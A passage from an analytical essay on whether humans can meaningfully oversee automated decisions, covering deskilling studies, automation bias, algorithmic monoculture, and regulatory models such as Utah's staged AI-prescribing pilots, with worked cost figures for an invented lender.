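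## Can people still check decisions they no longer make?

Most legal safeguards on automated decisions rely on a person who can catch the system's mistakes. European law provides for human intervention, British law provides for a review on request, and the invented lender's $5 decisions include some human review. All three depend on reviewers being able to spot mistakes, and automation may weaken that ability because reviewers no longer make the decisions themselves.

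Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in her 1983 paper on industrial plants, *Ironies of Automation*. Designers who think the human operator is unreliable automate as much of the job as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, and taking over requires more skill than usual because the plant is probably behaving strangely by then. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that later generations would never have done so.

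Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

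A company often installs a system because it does the job better than the staff, then asks the staff to confirm that it is doing the job well. They can't follow its calculations, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A lender that automates because its loan officers make too many mistakes therefore can't rely much on their review. The officers may still spot errors that the system misses, such as a file that belongs to a different applicant, but the more accurate the system is compared with them, the less the lender can rely on their approval.

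Automated decisions are easier to check in a loan office than in a power station in one respect and harder in another. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. A plant operator may have only seconds to respond, but a loan officer can spend an afternoon on a difficult file if the lender will pay for the time. Mistakes are harder to notice in a loan office, though. It is usually obvious when a plant goes badly wrong, whereas a good borrower whom the system refuses just goes away, so the error is easy to miss.

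When a task is automated, people who used to do it can lose their skill, new people may not learn it, reviewers can stop paying attention, and there may be fewer independent human decisions to compare the system against. Each of these problems can occur without the others. For example, experienced reviewers may approve every result without checking it, and attentive new reviewers may miss mistakes because they never learned to recognize them.

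### Skills that nobody practises

Airline pilots are a useful test of deskilling because many learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the display that shows which way to steer turned off, yet the group could mostly still control the aircraft well.

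They did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. None practised navigating without the flight computer, and only one got through an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was. When one altimeter gave false readings, five of the 16 never checked the others in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude.

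Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots before they started using automation, or compare them with pilots who had never used it, so some of the weaknesses may predate automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. That fits the idea that following along with the computer preserves the skill, but people who concentrate well may also navigate better anyway. If loan officers are like pilots, then after years of supervising software they may still sense when a decision looks odd, but be out of the habit of finding out why.

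During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The clinics used it only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

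The fall of six percentage points is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5), and the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose by almost three-quarters. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The new patients may also have differed from the earlier ones in unrecorded ways, although adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The two clinics with the highest detection rates saw the largest declines, as we would expect if their earlier rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

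It is also unclear whether the doctors lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues defend their before-and-after comparison by arguing that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in ability over a few months. The same reasoning makes it unlikely that three months of AI made them forget what a growth looks like. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it, which would be a problem of attention and may be easier to reverse. Results were more reassuring at another centre, which had similar software in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023.

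### People who never learn the job

Experienced staff forget skills gradually, but automation can keep newcomers from learning them from the first day. Trainee loan officers usually start with easy applications, which lenders are likely to automate first.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports average scores of 50% for those who had used the assistant and 67% for the others, but the paper gives a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need to check a machine's work. The programmers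 without AI ran into more errors during the tasks, and probably learned from fixing them. The assistant did not make its users significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Four programmers who had it do all the work averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to work, so the seven may have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after a session of at most 35 minutes, whereas a professional would have months to learn the library. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, but Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from tools that write code without waiting for questions. Anthropic, which sponsored the research and sells such tools, says people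 will still need the skill to catch errors when the stakes are high.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several other experiments, which had mixed results. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment with about 1,000 high-school students, an ordinary chatbot raised scores on mathematics practice problems by 48% but lowered marks by 17% in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and did not detectably lower exam marks. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gain went mainly to people who had asked for explanations.

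Software can therefore teach people as well as make them dependent on it. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts. They improved by almost one standard deviation. A lender could similarly let trainees decide each application before they see the system's recommendation. But this takes longer, and a lender that bought the system to save time has little reason to do it.

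Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across society, because the largest datasets record what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. A lender's records probably have the same gap. They show how quickly a new officer gets through files with the system's help, so she may look more productive than her predecessors until she has to work without it.

### Reviewers who stop looking

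Checking takes effort and helps only when the system is wrong. Dell'Acqua builds a simple model on this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A reviewer sees the system's recommendation, judges how likely it is to be right, and reads the file only if she has enough doubt to justify the effort. Suppose she reads a file only when she is less than 80% sure the recommendation is right (an invented figure). She then reads every file if the system is right 75% of the time in every kind of case, and none if it is right 85% of the time. The model assumes that reading a file always leads her to the right answer, so she makes no errors with the worse system and 15 in every 100 decisions with the better one.

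Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a job that required mathematics. The applicants' details came from an international survey that had tested their numeracy, so each application had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without AI. Others received a randomly assigned tool that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about 30 seconds on each application, compared with about 20 seconds for those without AI and 19 for those with the 85% tool.

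The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Recruiters made the right choice in 72.3% of cases without AI, 74.4% with the better tool and 75.4% with the worse one. The difference between the two tools could easily be chance. On a second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence, the worse tool's advantage was borderline statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that a new experiment would find the same difference in accuracy. The instructions also described the tools differently (the company was "very pleased" with one and "pleased" with the other), so the wording may explain some of the results.

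Collins draws the opposite lesson from these figures, that the recruiters would have done better to follow the better tool more often. On its own, that tool would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters' changes made the results about 11 percentage points worse. They followed its advice in roughly 74% of cases. Together, these averages imply that they overruled it about 26 times per 100 applications, rightly about eight times and wrongly about 18. They caught around half of the tool's 15 mistakes but spoiled more than twice as many correct decisions, so a report on human oversight that counted only the mistakes caught would make their record look better than it was.

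The model's weak point is that a reviewer who makes an effort can still be wrong, and these recruiters were right less often than the tool. Experience did not solve this problem. The most experienced recruiters did better than the others with the 75% tool but worse with the more accurate ones, because they were more willing to trust their own judgement. The managers who overruled job tests seem to have made a similar mistake.

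A reviewer helps only if she corrects more errors than she adds. Suppose she corrects half of a system's mistakes. If the system makes 15 mistakes in 100 decisions, she can wrongly change up to seven of the 85 correct decisions and still reduce the total number of errors. If it makes only five mistakes, she can wrongly change no more than two of the 95 correct decisions. Reviewers therefore need to be more careful about overruling a system as it improves, and they have fewer mistakes to practise on.

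Automation bias is the opposite failure, and it is especially harmful when a system's mistakes favour one group. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, describes the experiment by Wilson and colleagues on biased hiring recommendations. People who worked without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, but those who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Although 90% is the highest figure rather than the average, it suggests that fair-minded reviewers are not enough to protect applicants. A reviewer usually sees only a few candidates at a time. If two are about equally good, choosing either looks reasonable, so the bias becomes visible only when someone adds up hundreds of choices.

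### Nothing left to compare with

A lender with skilled and attentive reviewers still needs to know whether its system does better than people would. To find out, it needs decisions that people made without the system. Once every loan officer sees a score before deciding, the lender gets no new decisions of that kind.

Comparing examinations with and without AI can mislead, as the Polish clinics show. Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of patients with its help and 22.4% without it. The later figures alone make the software look helpful. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit in earlier randomised trials may have appeared because regular use of AI had made the doctors worse when they worked without it. But if the fall in the Polish clinics had another cause, such as a heavier workload, it would have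 affected examinations with AI too, and the software would have limited the decline.

The necessity test depends on whether the system is compared with the staff as they are now or as they used to be. Suppose a lender's staff once made errors in 12% of cases, but after three years of reviewing scores they make errors in 15% when working alone, while the system's error rate is 13% (all invented figures). The system is two percentage points better than the present staff but one point worse than the same staff used to be. For a lender deciding what to do tomorrow, the alternative to the system is its present staff. A regulator who wants to know whether automation improved lending should compare the system with the staff as they were. Otherwise, a lender could strengthen its case for automation by letting its staff get worse, much as an employer can help cause the surge in applications that it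 then needs software to handle.

Old records are only a partial substitute, because applicants and economic conditions change. It is also getting harder to be sure that a person has decided alone. In the first pilot for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Explicit warnings in the second pilot reduced this only to about 25%. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform and checking recordings of participants' screens. A lender can control the software on its own computers, but probably not what a loan officer does on a phone.

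### When oversight becomes an excuse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking the policies expect of them. Green argues that the requirement can make matters worse, because lawmakers assume people can do this checking, and so it lends legitimacy to systems that governments should not be using. If a system then harms someone, the agency and the software company can both blame the official who approved the decision.

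Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that the kind of oversight it proposes works. The public could then review the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the system.

The recruiters' results support Green's doubts about reviewers who see only the facts the software has already used. Those doubts are weaker when reviewers have information the software lacks, as did the staff who adjusted credit recommendations for customers they had dealt with. The doubts also don't count much against appeals, which let someone like Catherine Taylor, whom a background check had wrongly flagged, bring in new evidence.

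It is harder to test whether oversight makes bad systems look acceptable, because we would have to know which systems governments would have rejected without the promise of human review. But a vendor whose software makes too many mistakes has a clear incentive to promise it, because telling the buyer that a person will catch the mistakes is much cheaper than improving the software.

### Skills nobody misses

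Some lost skills don't matter. Bank clerks once added long columns of figures by hand. Few could do it now, and customers are no worse off. Even Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because programmers can easily correct small mistakes with AI or a web search. A skill is worth keeping if people need it to discover a failure or recover from one. A loan officer can safely forget the formula for monthly repayments, but if she forgets how to tell whether a self-employed applicant's accounts make sense, she may not notice when the system has misread them.

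People can also check a system without being able to do its job. A lender, for example, can compare the number of defaults with the number its system predicted, and compare approval rates between groups of similar applicants. Such statistics can also reveal the kind of bias that participants followed in Wilson and colleagues' study.

But rare mistakes are hard to find with statistics. Suppose a fault in a lender's data makes it refuse 50 good applicants a year. Its refusals rise from 3,000 to 3,050 out of 10,000, about as much as they might vary by chance. Default rates wouldn't reveal the fault either, because none of the 50 got a loan. But an officer who opened one of their files might see it immediately.

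Interpreting the statistics also takes some knowledge of lending. If defaults rise, somebody has to work out whether the system has deteriorated, the economy has weakened or the lender has started attracting a different kind of customer. A lender that once employed 30 loan officers may need only one statistician and two experienced underwriters to do this. The reply is therefore a good argument against keeping every job, but a weaker one for letting all the expertise go.

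### What lost checking costs the lender

In the lender's calculation, k is the cost per decision of lost checking capacity. We can now calculate it, still using invented figures. The lender makes 10,000 decisions a year, and 10% are wrong with human review. Suppose the software alone makes 2,000 errors and the reviewers catch half, leaving 1,000. After a few years, they catch only 40%, leaving 1,200. At $500 each, the extra 200 errors cost $100,000 a year, so k is $10.

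Write q for the software's own error rate, h₀ for the share of errors that reviewers used to catch, h₁ for the share they catch now, and L for the loss per error. Then

k = q(h₀ − h₁)L = 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.40) × $500 = $10

Automation originally saved the lender $20 a decision in running costs and $10 in errors. The decline in checking eliminates the $10 saving in errors but leaves the $20 saving in running costs, so the system still meets the efficiency standard unless v, the weight of a person's claim to a human decision, is more than $20.

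However, the result of a strict necessity test may change. The final error rate is now 12%, the same as when staff decided applications themselves. If staff could still decide them that accurately, and a human decision is less intrusive, the system would now fail the test it passed when the lender bought it. If the staff's error rate without the system has risen to 13%, the system still passes.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors left per year | k per decision | Gain per decision after k |
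|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | $0 | $30 |
| 40% | 1,200 | $10 | $20 |
| 20% | 1,600 | $30 | $0 |
| 0% | 2,000 | $50 | −$20 |

The last row puts Green's worry into figures. The software looks like a bargain only because it comes with review. If the reviewers approve everything, the lender loses $20 on every decision, and removing the reviewers would reduce that loss by at most $5.

A fall from 50% to 40% is a decline of one-fifth, about the same proportion as the fall in detection at the Polish clinics. This similarity makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, since the clinics' results may have had other causes and looking for growths is very different from reviewing loans. To estimate k properly, a lender would have to slip files with known errors into its reviewers' work and track how many they caught each year.

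The formula also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. If they change 5% of the software's 8,000 correct decisions, they add 400 errors. Reviewers who behaved like the recruiters with the 85% tool would do more harm than good, and k could then be negative, because the lender would benefit if reviewers lost the confidence to overrule the system. Better software also makes k smaller. If the software made only 500 errors a year, the same decline in checking would leave 50 more of them uncorrected and cost $2.50 a decision.

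But k may be much larger in a bad year. If a recession makes the software's data misleading and its errors double to 4,000, the decline in checking costs $20 a decision. The lender may also want to turn the system off for a while. Its staff could have taken over when the system was new, but if they no longer can, the lender has to keep using a faulty system or stop lending. The formula leaves out the cost of being in that position. Keeping experienced staff is partly insurance against this.

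How much of this insurance a lender needs depends on how easily it could hire underwriters in an emergency. Hiring them is fairly easy while other lenders still employ and train them. Each lender that automates makes hiring harder for the rest, but has no reason to include that effect in its own k.

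## Is there a workable rule between the two standards?

A lender can use the right figures, get the right answer for itself and still contribute to a bad result for everyone. Its calculation covers only its own costs and applicants, and its competitors are probably making the same calculation.

Trained underwriters are the simplest example. They change jobs, so a lender that trains one is partly training her for its competitors. Suppose, using invented figures, that training costs $50,000, a skilled underwriter is worth $80,000 in an emergency to whoever employs her, and there is an even chance she will have moved to a rival by then. The training is worth its cost to the industry, but it is worth only $40,000 to the lender paying for it. That lender would do better to hire another lender's trainee when the need arises, but if every lender plans to do this, there will be no trainees to hire.

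The efficiency standard includes this loss in principle, because it covers everyone's losses, but no single lender can estimate it. A necessity test misses it too, because it compares the system only with the lender's own staff.

The size of the loss depends on how quickly lenders could train new people. If it takes three months, the industry can manage with a few experts to teach them. Software could help by giving trainees old applications and immediately showing them which borrowers repaid, so they don't have to wait years to find out. But the files don't show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. In a recession, many lenders might also need underwriters at once, and three months would be a long time to wait.

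### When everyone buys the same system

Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

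An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Two employers are considering the same applicants, one of whom is outstanding and the rest ordinary. Each employer's recruiters recognise the outstanding applicant 60% of the time, independently of the other employer's recruiters. The software recognises her 80% of the time, but if it misses her, it misses her for both employers. The table gives one employer's chance of hiring her.

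| This employer uses | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 42% | 36% |
| The software | 56% | 40% |

Each employer does better with the software whatever the other does, so both buy it, and each one's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant falls from 42% with recruiters to 40%. The chance that one of them hires her falls from 84% to 80%, because two independent attempts find her more often than one better attempt. That chance is highest, at 92%, when one employer uses recruiters and the other uses software. But the employer with recruiters would gain by switching, so this arrangement wouldn't last.

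Both employers made the right choice. A regulator who checked each one separately would find the software more accurate than that employer's recruiters, so the software would pass a necessity test at both.

But the effect is usually small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, the hires are worth about 4% less than they would be with recruiters. In another, with three firms, the difference is about 0.2%. They can construct cases with much larger losses, but also models in which sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps. The problem disappears if the software is good enough, which in the invented example means above 84%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

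Looking only at overall welfare can obscure what happens to particular people. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse one creditworthy applicant in ten (an invented figure). If their mistakes are independent, all five wrongly refuse only one creditworthy applicant in 100,000. If they share a system, all five refuse one in ten. Each lender makes the same number of mistakes either way, so the errors cost each lender the same, but with a shared system far more people can't get a loan from any of the five.

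Human mistakes are not fully independent, because loan officers at different lenders look at the same credit scores and may share the same prejudices. But their mistakes vary more than those made by copies of one program. Some philosophers argue that a foolish refusal by a single employer doesn't wrong the applicant, since employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests well. On this view, shutting someone out of most of the available jobs or loans does need a justification, and the benefit to each company may not be a good enough one.

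Competition should correct some of this. A lender can make money by finding good borrowers whom everyone else refuses. But it can't learn that they are good without lending to some of them, and it won't do that if it follows its own software. Switching vendors may not help if both vendors trained their systems on similar data.

Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but reject different people. A lender could choose among them at random for each applicant, with little or no loss of accuracy. The danger of monoculture is therefore a better argument against sharing one system than for keeping human decision-makers, who are only one source of variety.

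### Many small handovers

Kulveit and colleagues make the much broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An official who receives an unlawful instruction can object, leak it or resign. An office that replaces its officials with software removes their mistakes, but also removes people who could refuse. Each replacement may be sensible, yet together they could leave people with little influence over institutions, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes a similar warning from Critch and Russell about competitive pressure on institutions to speed up by automating.

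*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A more immediate problem is that the argument gives a lender almost nothing to weigh, because one lender's contribution to the loss of human influence is close to zero, much as one car's exhaust makes no visible difference to a city's air. If the argument is right, it gives lawmakers a reason to limit the total, but it doesn't give a lender a reason to refuse a particular system.

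People's power to refuse can also do harm. The mortgage underwriters who overrode their software's recommendations were more likely to do so in favour of white applicants. The argument for keeping that power is most convincing for officials who use force or can cut off someone's income, where a refusal to obey may be the last protection against abuse, and much less convincing for car loans.

All these arguments involve accepting worse decisions now to avoid a loss later. If the invented lender leaves every decision to staff, who make errors in 12% of cases, instead of its system, which would make them in 10%, it makes 200 more wrong decisions a year. The people affected could reasonably object that they are being harmed to prevent a disaster that may never happen. This objection is strong against a ban but weaker against a precaution that demands little, so it matters how much protection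 each rule provides and what people give up for it.

### A burden of proof that rises with the stakes

One compromise is to let organisations automate minor decisions freely and require stronger evidence as the possible harm grows. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which supervises trials of AI in medicine, works roughly this way. The office explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. For example, it has excluded controlled drugs from every prescribing trial so far.

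This protects people where a mistake would hurt them most, without adding requirements for minor matters such as library fines. The main difficulty is gathering the evidence. If staff make errors in 12% of cases and a system in 10%, a lender has to audit about 2,000 decisions by each before the gap is twice its standard error. A large bank can do that, but a credit union with 1,000 applications a year would need several years. A demanding standard could therefore limit automation to the largest firms, or push small ones towards a vendor whose evidence comes from other lenders' customers, which would encourage monoculture.

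Organisations can evade the rule by dividing a serious decision into minor ones. For example, one system might score loan applicants, another sort the scores and a third send low scorers to a slow queue. Each may look harmless, but together they decide who gets the loan. Regulators would have to judge the stakes by what finally happens to the applicant. They would also have to apply the word "reversible" carefully, since restoring a driver's account doesn't restore the income lost while it was suspended.

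The decision to automate can also be hard to reverse. A lender that dismisses its loan officers may not be able to go back to using them next year, as it could if it had moved them to other roles. It would make sense to require more evidence for automating with dismissals than for automating with reassignments, even though both affect the same number of applicants.

### Asking before anything is bought

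In 2011, Eric Baumer and Six Silberman, who study how people use computers, proposed that designers ask whether an equally viable approach using little or no technology could replace what they planned to build. At a conference in 2020, Solon Barocas and colleagues discussed the wider question of when not to design, build or deploy a system.

The question takes a few days' work and is useful if asked before a purchase, while an employer with too many applicants can still consider limiting applications or drawing lots. Once the employer has a contract, a project team and perhaps fewer recruiters, the answer may have changed.

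It is also very easy to evade. An organisation can write its answer after making the decision. "Equally viable" has the same weakness as "equally effective", because an organisation can call an alternative less viable if it costs any more. Canadian departments must publish their answers, which at least lets outsiders criticise them.

An organisation would find the question harder to evade if it also had to measure how well its staff were doing. It would have to do this before installing the system, because once every officer sees a score, none of them is deciding unaided. The invented lender could have a second officer decide 500 recent applications without seeing the first officer's decision. At $25 each, that would cost $12,500, half of one month's expected gain from the system. The lender would learn how often two officers disagree, though not who was right, and would have a record to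 compare with later results. If the officers disagreed on a third of the files, the lender would have a much better case for automation than if it had only the vendor's marketing material.

### A person for anyone who asks

Another possibility is to automate by default and let people choose a human decision. This avoids having to guess v, the weight of a person's claim to a human decision, because the people who care most can say so.

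California has adopted a partial version of such a rule. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026 (CPPA, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*), but businesses that use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the technology requirements (CPPA, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025). These include decisions about jobs, finance, housing and education (National Law Review).

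Businesses must tell people about the technology and offer a link to opt out. However, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that they need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer. A business can therefore choose between a human decision at the start and a human review at the end. Most will probably prefer the appeal, because fewer people will use it. An appeal is enough for someone who wants a mistake corrected, but not for someone who objects to a machine judging her at all.

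The rules also cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which leaves out decisions with human involvement, as Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* points out. A business can avoid the rules by having a competent person make the decision, which is fine, or by claiming that one does. An organisation can easily make that claim in good faith, as with the British employers who mistakenly thought their managers were reviewing every candidate.

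If 8% of the invented lender's applicants asked for a human decision (an invented figure), the lender would give up the $30 gain on 800 decisions, or $24,000 a year. Some of those applicants would value a human decision at much less than $30 and choose it only because it was free. A fee would discourage them, but it would also limit the choice to people with money to spare, and applicants for expensive loans usually have little. If the staff make more mistakes than the system, the lender should tell applicants so. A lender that doesn't want to offer the choice could undermine it by making human decisions so slow that nobody asks for one.

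Letting applicants choose a person also only partly preserves the lender's ability to check the system, because the officers who stay in practice see an unusual group of applicants. If people with complicated finances are more likely to ask for a person, the officers will make more mistakes than the system simply because their cases are harder. The lender could then wrongly conclude that it no longer needs the officers.

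### Practice without the machine

Aviation preserves human skills by requiring people to use them. American airline pilots, for example, must requalify if they haven't made at least three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand.

The rule has to require practice in the right skills. The 747 pilots in the simulator study could still control the aircraft but had trouble navigating without the computer, and practising landings would not have fixed that. Similarly, a loan officer needs to practise not only adding up an applicant's debts but also working out whether a self-employed applicant's accounts make sense, and calling him when they don't.

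Lenders have an advantage over airlines because they have a large stock of old cases. An officer could decide 500 archived applications a year without seeing the system's score, then find out which of the approved borrowers repaid. At $25 each, this would cost $12,500 a year and put no applicant at risk. But she would know that her decisions had no consequences, and she couldn't ask the applicants anything. A lender that only wanted to satisfy a regulator could give her easy files at quiet times, so somebody would have to choose her files and include some that the system got wrong.

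### Review that loosens in stages

Utah is trying a rule that starts with a person approving everything and relaxes as the evidence comes in. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported in October that the state had allowed Nolla Health to have AI prescribe acne treatments, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, each day. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI may offer adults only topical treatments and may not treat severe acne.

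The state office's general description of such pilots is stricter. Two physicians approve each prescription at first, and a company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has never missed a condition that should have made it stop. A company that misses a target stays at its current stage. Patients can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time.

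Staged review fits the evidence better than a single decision made in advance, because nobody can prove how a system performs before it has treated anyone. The car lender had the same problem with its machine. The company also pays for full review only at the beginning.

But the early stages are too small to reveal rare mistakes. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong. There is about a 90% chance that the first 100 contain no such mistake, and about a 60% chance for the first 500. Review then becomes lightest just as the number of patients grows. Stages of this size are acceptable for acne cream but far too small for a drug that could kill someone.

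Agreement is also a weak measure of quality. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. If they saw the recommendation first, some of that agreement may be automation bias, and reviewers who were getting careless would make the system look ready for the next stage. Physicians could write down their own choice before seeing the AI's. This takes longer, but the agreement rate would then show how often they reached the same decision independently.

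A draft law that Utah published on 24 November 2026 defines review strictly. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must have authority to change it. The draft excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete, and letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. It also excludes review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

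Under that definition, the second and third stages of the acne pilot involve no meaningful review. The draft would still allow such a system, but only under a temporary agreement with the state, and patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice. This is more honest than calling a weekly sample human oversight. It also gives the company a reason to find its own mistakes, but only if patients notice the harm and can afford a lawyer.

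An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows what can go wrong before the first stage begins. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that nobody had told the board about the agreement until the system was live. Its medical objection was that a renewal is an occasion to look for side effects, new drug interactions and doses that need changing. If so, renewing a prescription looked like paperwork but included some of the checking, and a company that measures only whether the AI renews the right prescriptions won't notice the problems that clinicians used to catch at renewal.

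The state has since tightened the conditions, so the AI can move to lighter review for a group of drugs only after 250 prescriptions in that group, instead of 250 in total. Physicians would then check a random sample of roughly 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In November, Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a medical practitioner was still authorising every request. So review doesn't become lighter automatically, though a company that pays for full review much longer than it expected may press the state to relax the targets.

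### Approvals that expire

Utah's approvals are also temporary. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which Nolla signed, runs for 12 months from launch. The state can grant up to two one-year extensions and can end an agreement at any time. If it does, the ordinary rules apply again and patients go back to physicians.

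An expiry date means that a company must defend its system again with current evidence if it wants to keep using it, instead of leaving critics to make the case for stopping it. But the company is then less certain that it can keep the system. A lender, for example, may be reluctant to spend $1 million on a system that it might have to switch off in a year, so longer approvals make sense for expensive systems with modest risks.

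The expiry date only matters if enough people can still do the work without AI. Utah has thousands of physicians who will still know how to treat acne in 2027. A lender whose loan officers have left can't go back to them, so the regulator will probably renew the approval. An approval that expires therefore also needs a rule that keeps enough people in practice.

### Leaving a random 5% to people

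The lender could keep staff in practice by having them decide a random 5% of applications without seeing the system's score. All the figures here are invented, as before. With 10,000 applications a year, staff would decide 500, and the lender would forgo the $30 gain from automating each one, or $15,000 a year.

The benefit comes from the other 9,500 decisions, which the same officers review. In the earlier example, the decline in their ability to catch errors cost the lender $10 a decision, which is $95,000 a year on these cases. The 5% caseload pays for itself if it prevents $15,000 of that loss, or about 16%. The share of the system's errors that the officers caught had fallen from 50% to 40%, so keeping it at 41.6% would be enough, which means catching about 30 more errors a year.

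In general, if s is the share of cases that staff decide, g the gain from automating a decision and k the cost of lost checking capacity, the caseload has to prevent at least this share of the loss:

p = sg / ((1 − s)k)

| Share decided by staff | Decisions a year | Cost a year | Share of the skill loss it must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $3,000 | 3% |
| 5% | 500 | $15,000 | 16% |
| 10% | 1,000 | $30,000 | 33% |
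| 20% | 2,000 | $60,000 | 75% |

Above 25%, the caseload costs more than it could save. Nobody knows how much skill a 5% caseload would preserve. Five officers would each decide 100 applications a year, about two a week, which may be enough to maintain their skill. Thirty officers would each decide about 17 a year, which probably isn't enough. The lender could start with 5%, keep testing the officers with planted errors, and adjust the share if the officers began to miss more errors.

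The right share also falls as the software improves. Suppose the software makes only 500 errors a year and reviewers used to catch half. Automation then gains $67.50 a decision, because the gap between its error rate and the staff's 12% is wider, while k falls to $2.50. A 5% caseload would cost $33,750 and save at most $23,750. A 1% caseload would cost $6,750 and would still pay for itself if it prevented about 27% of the loss.

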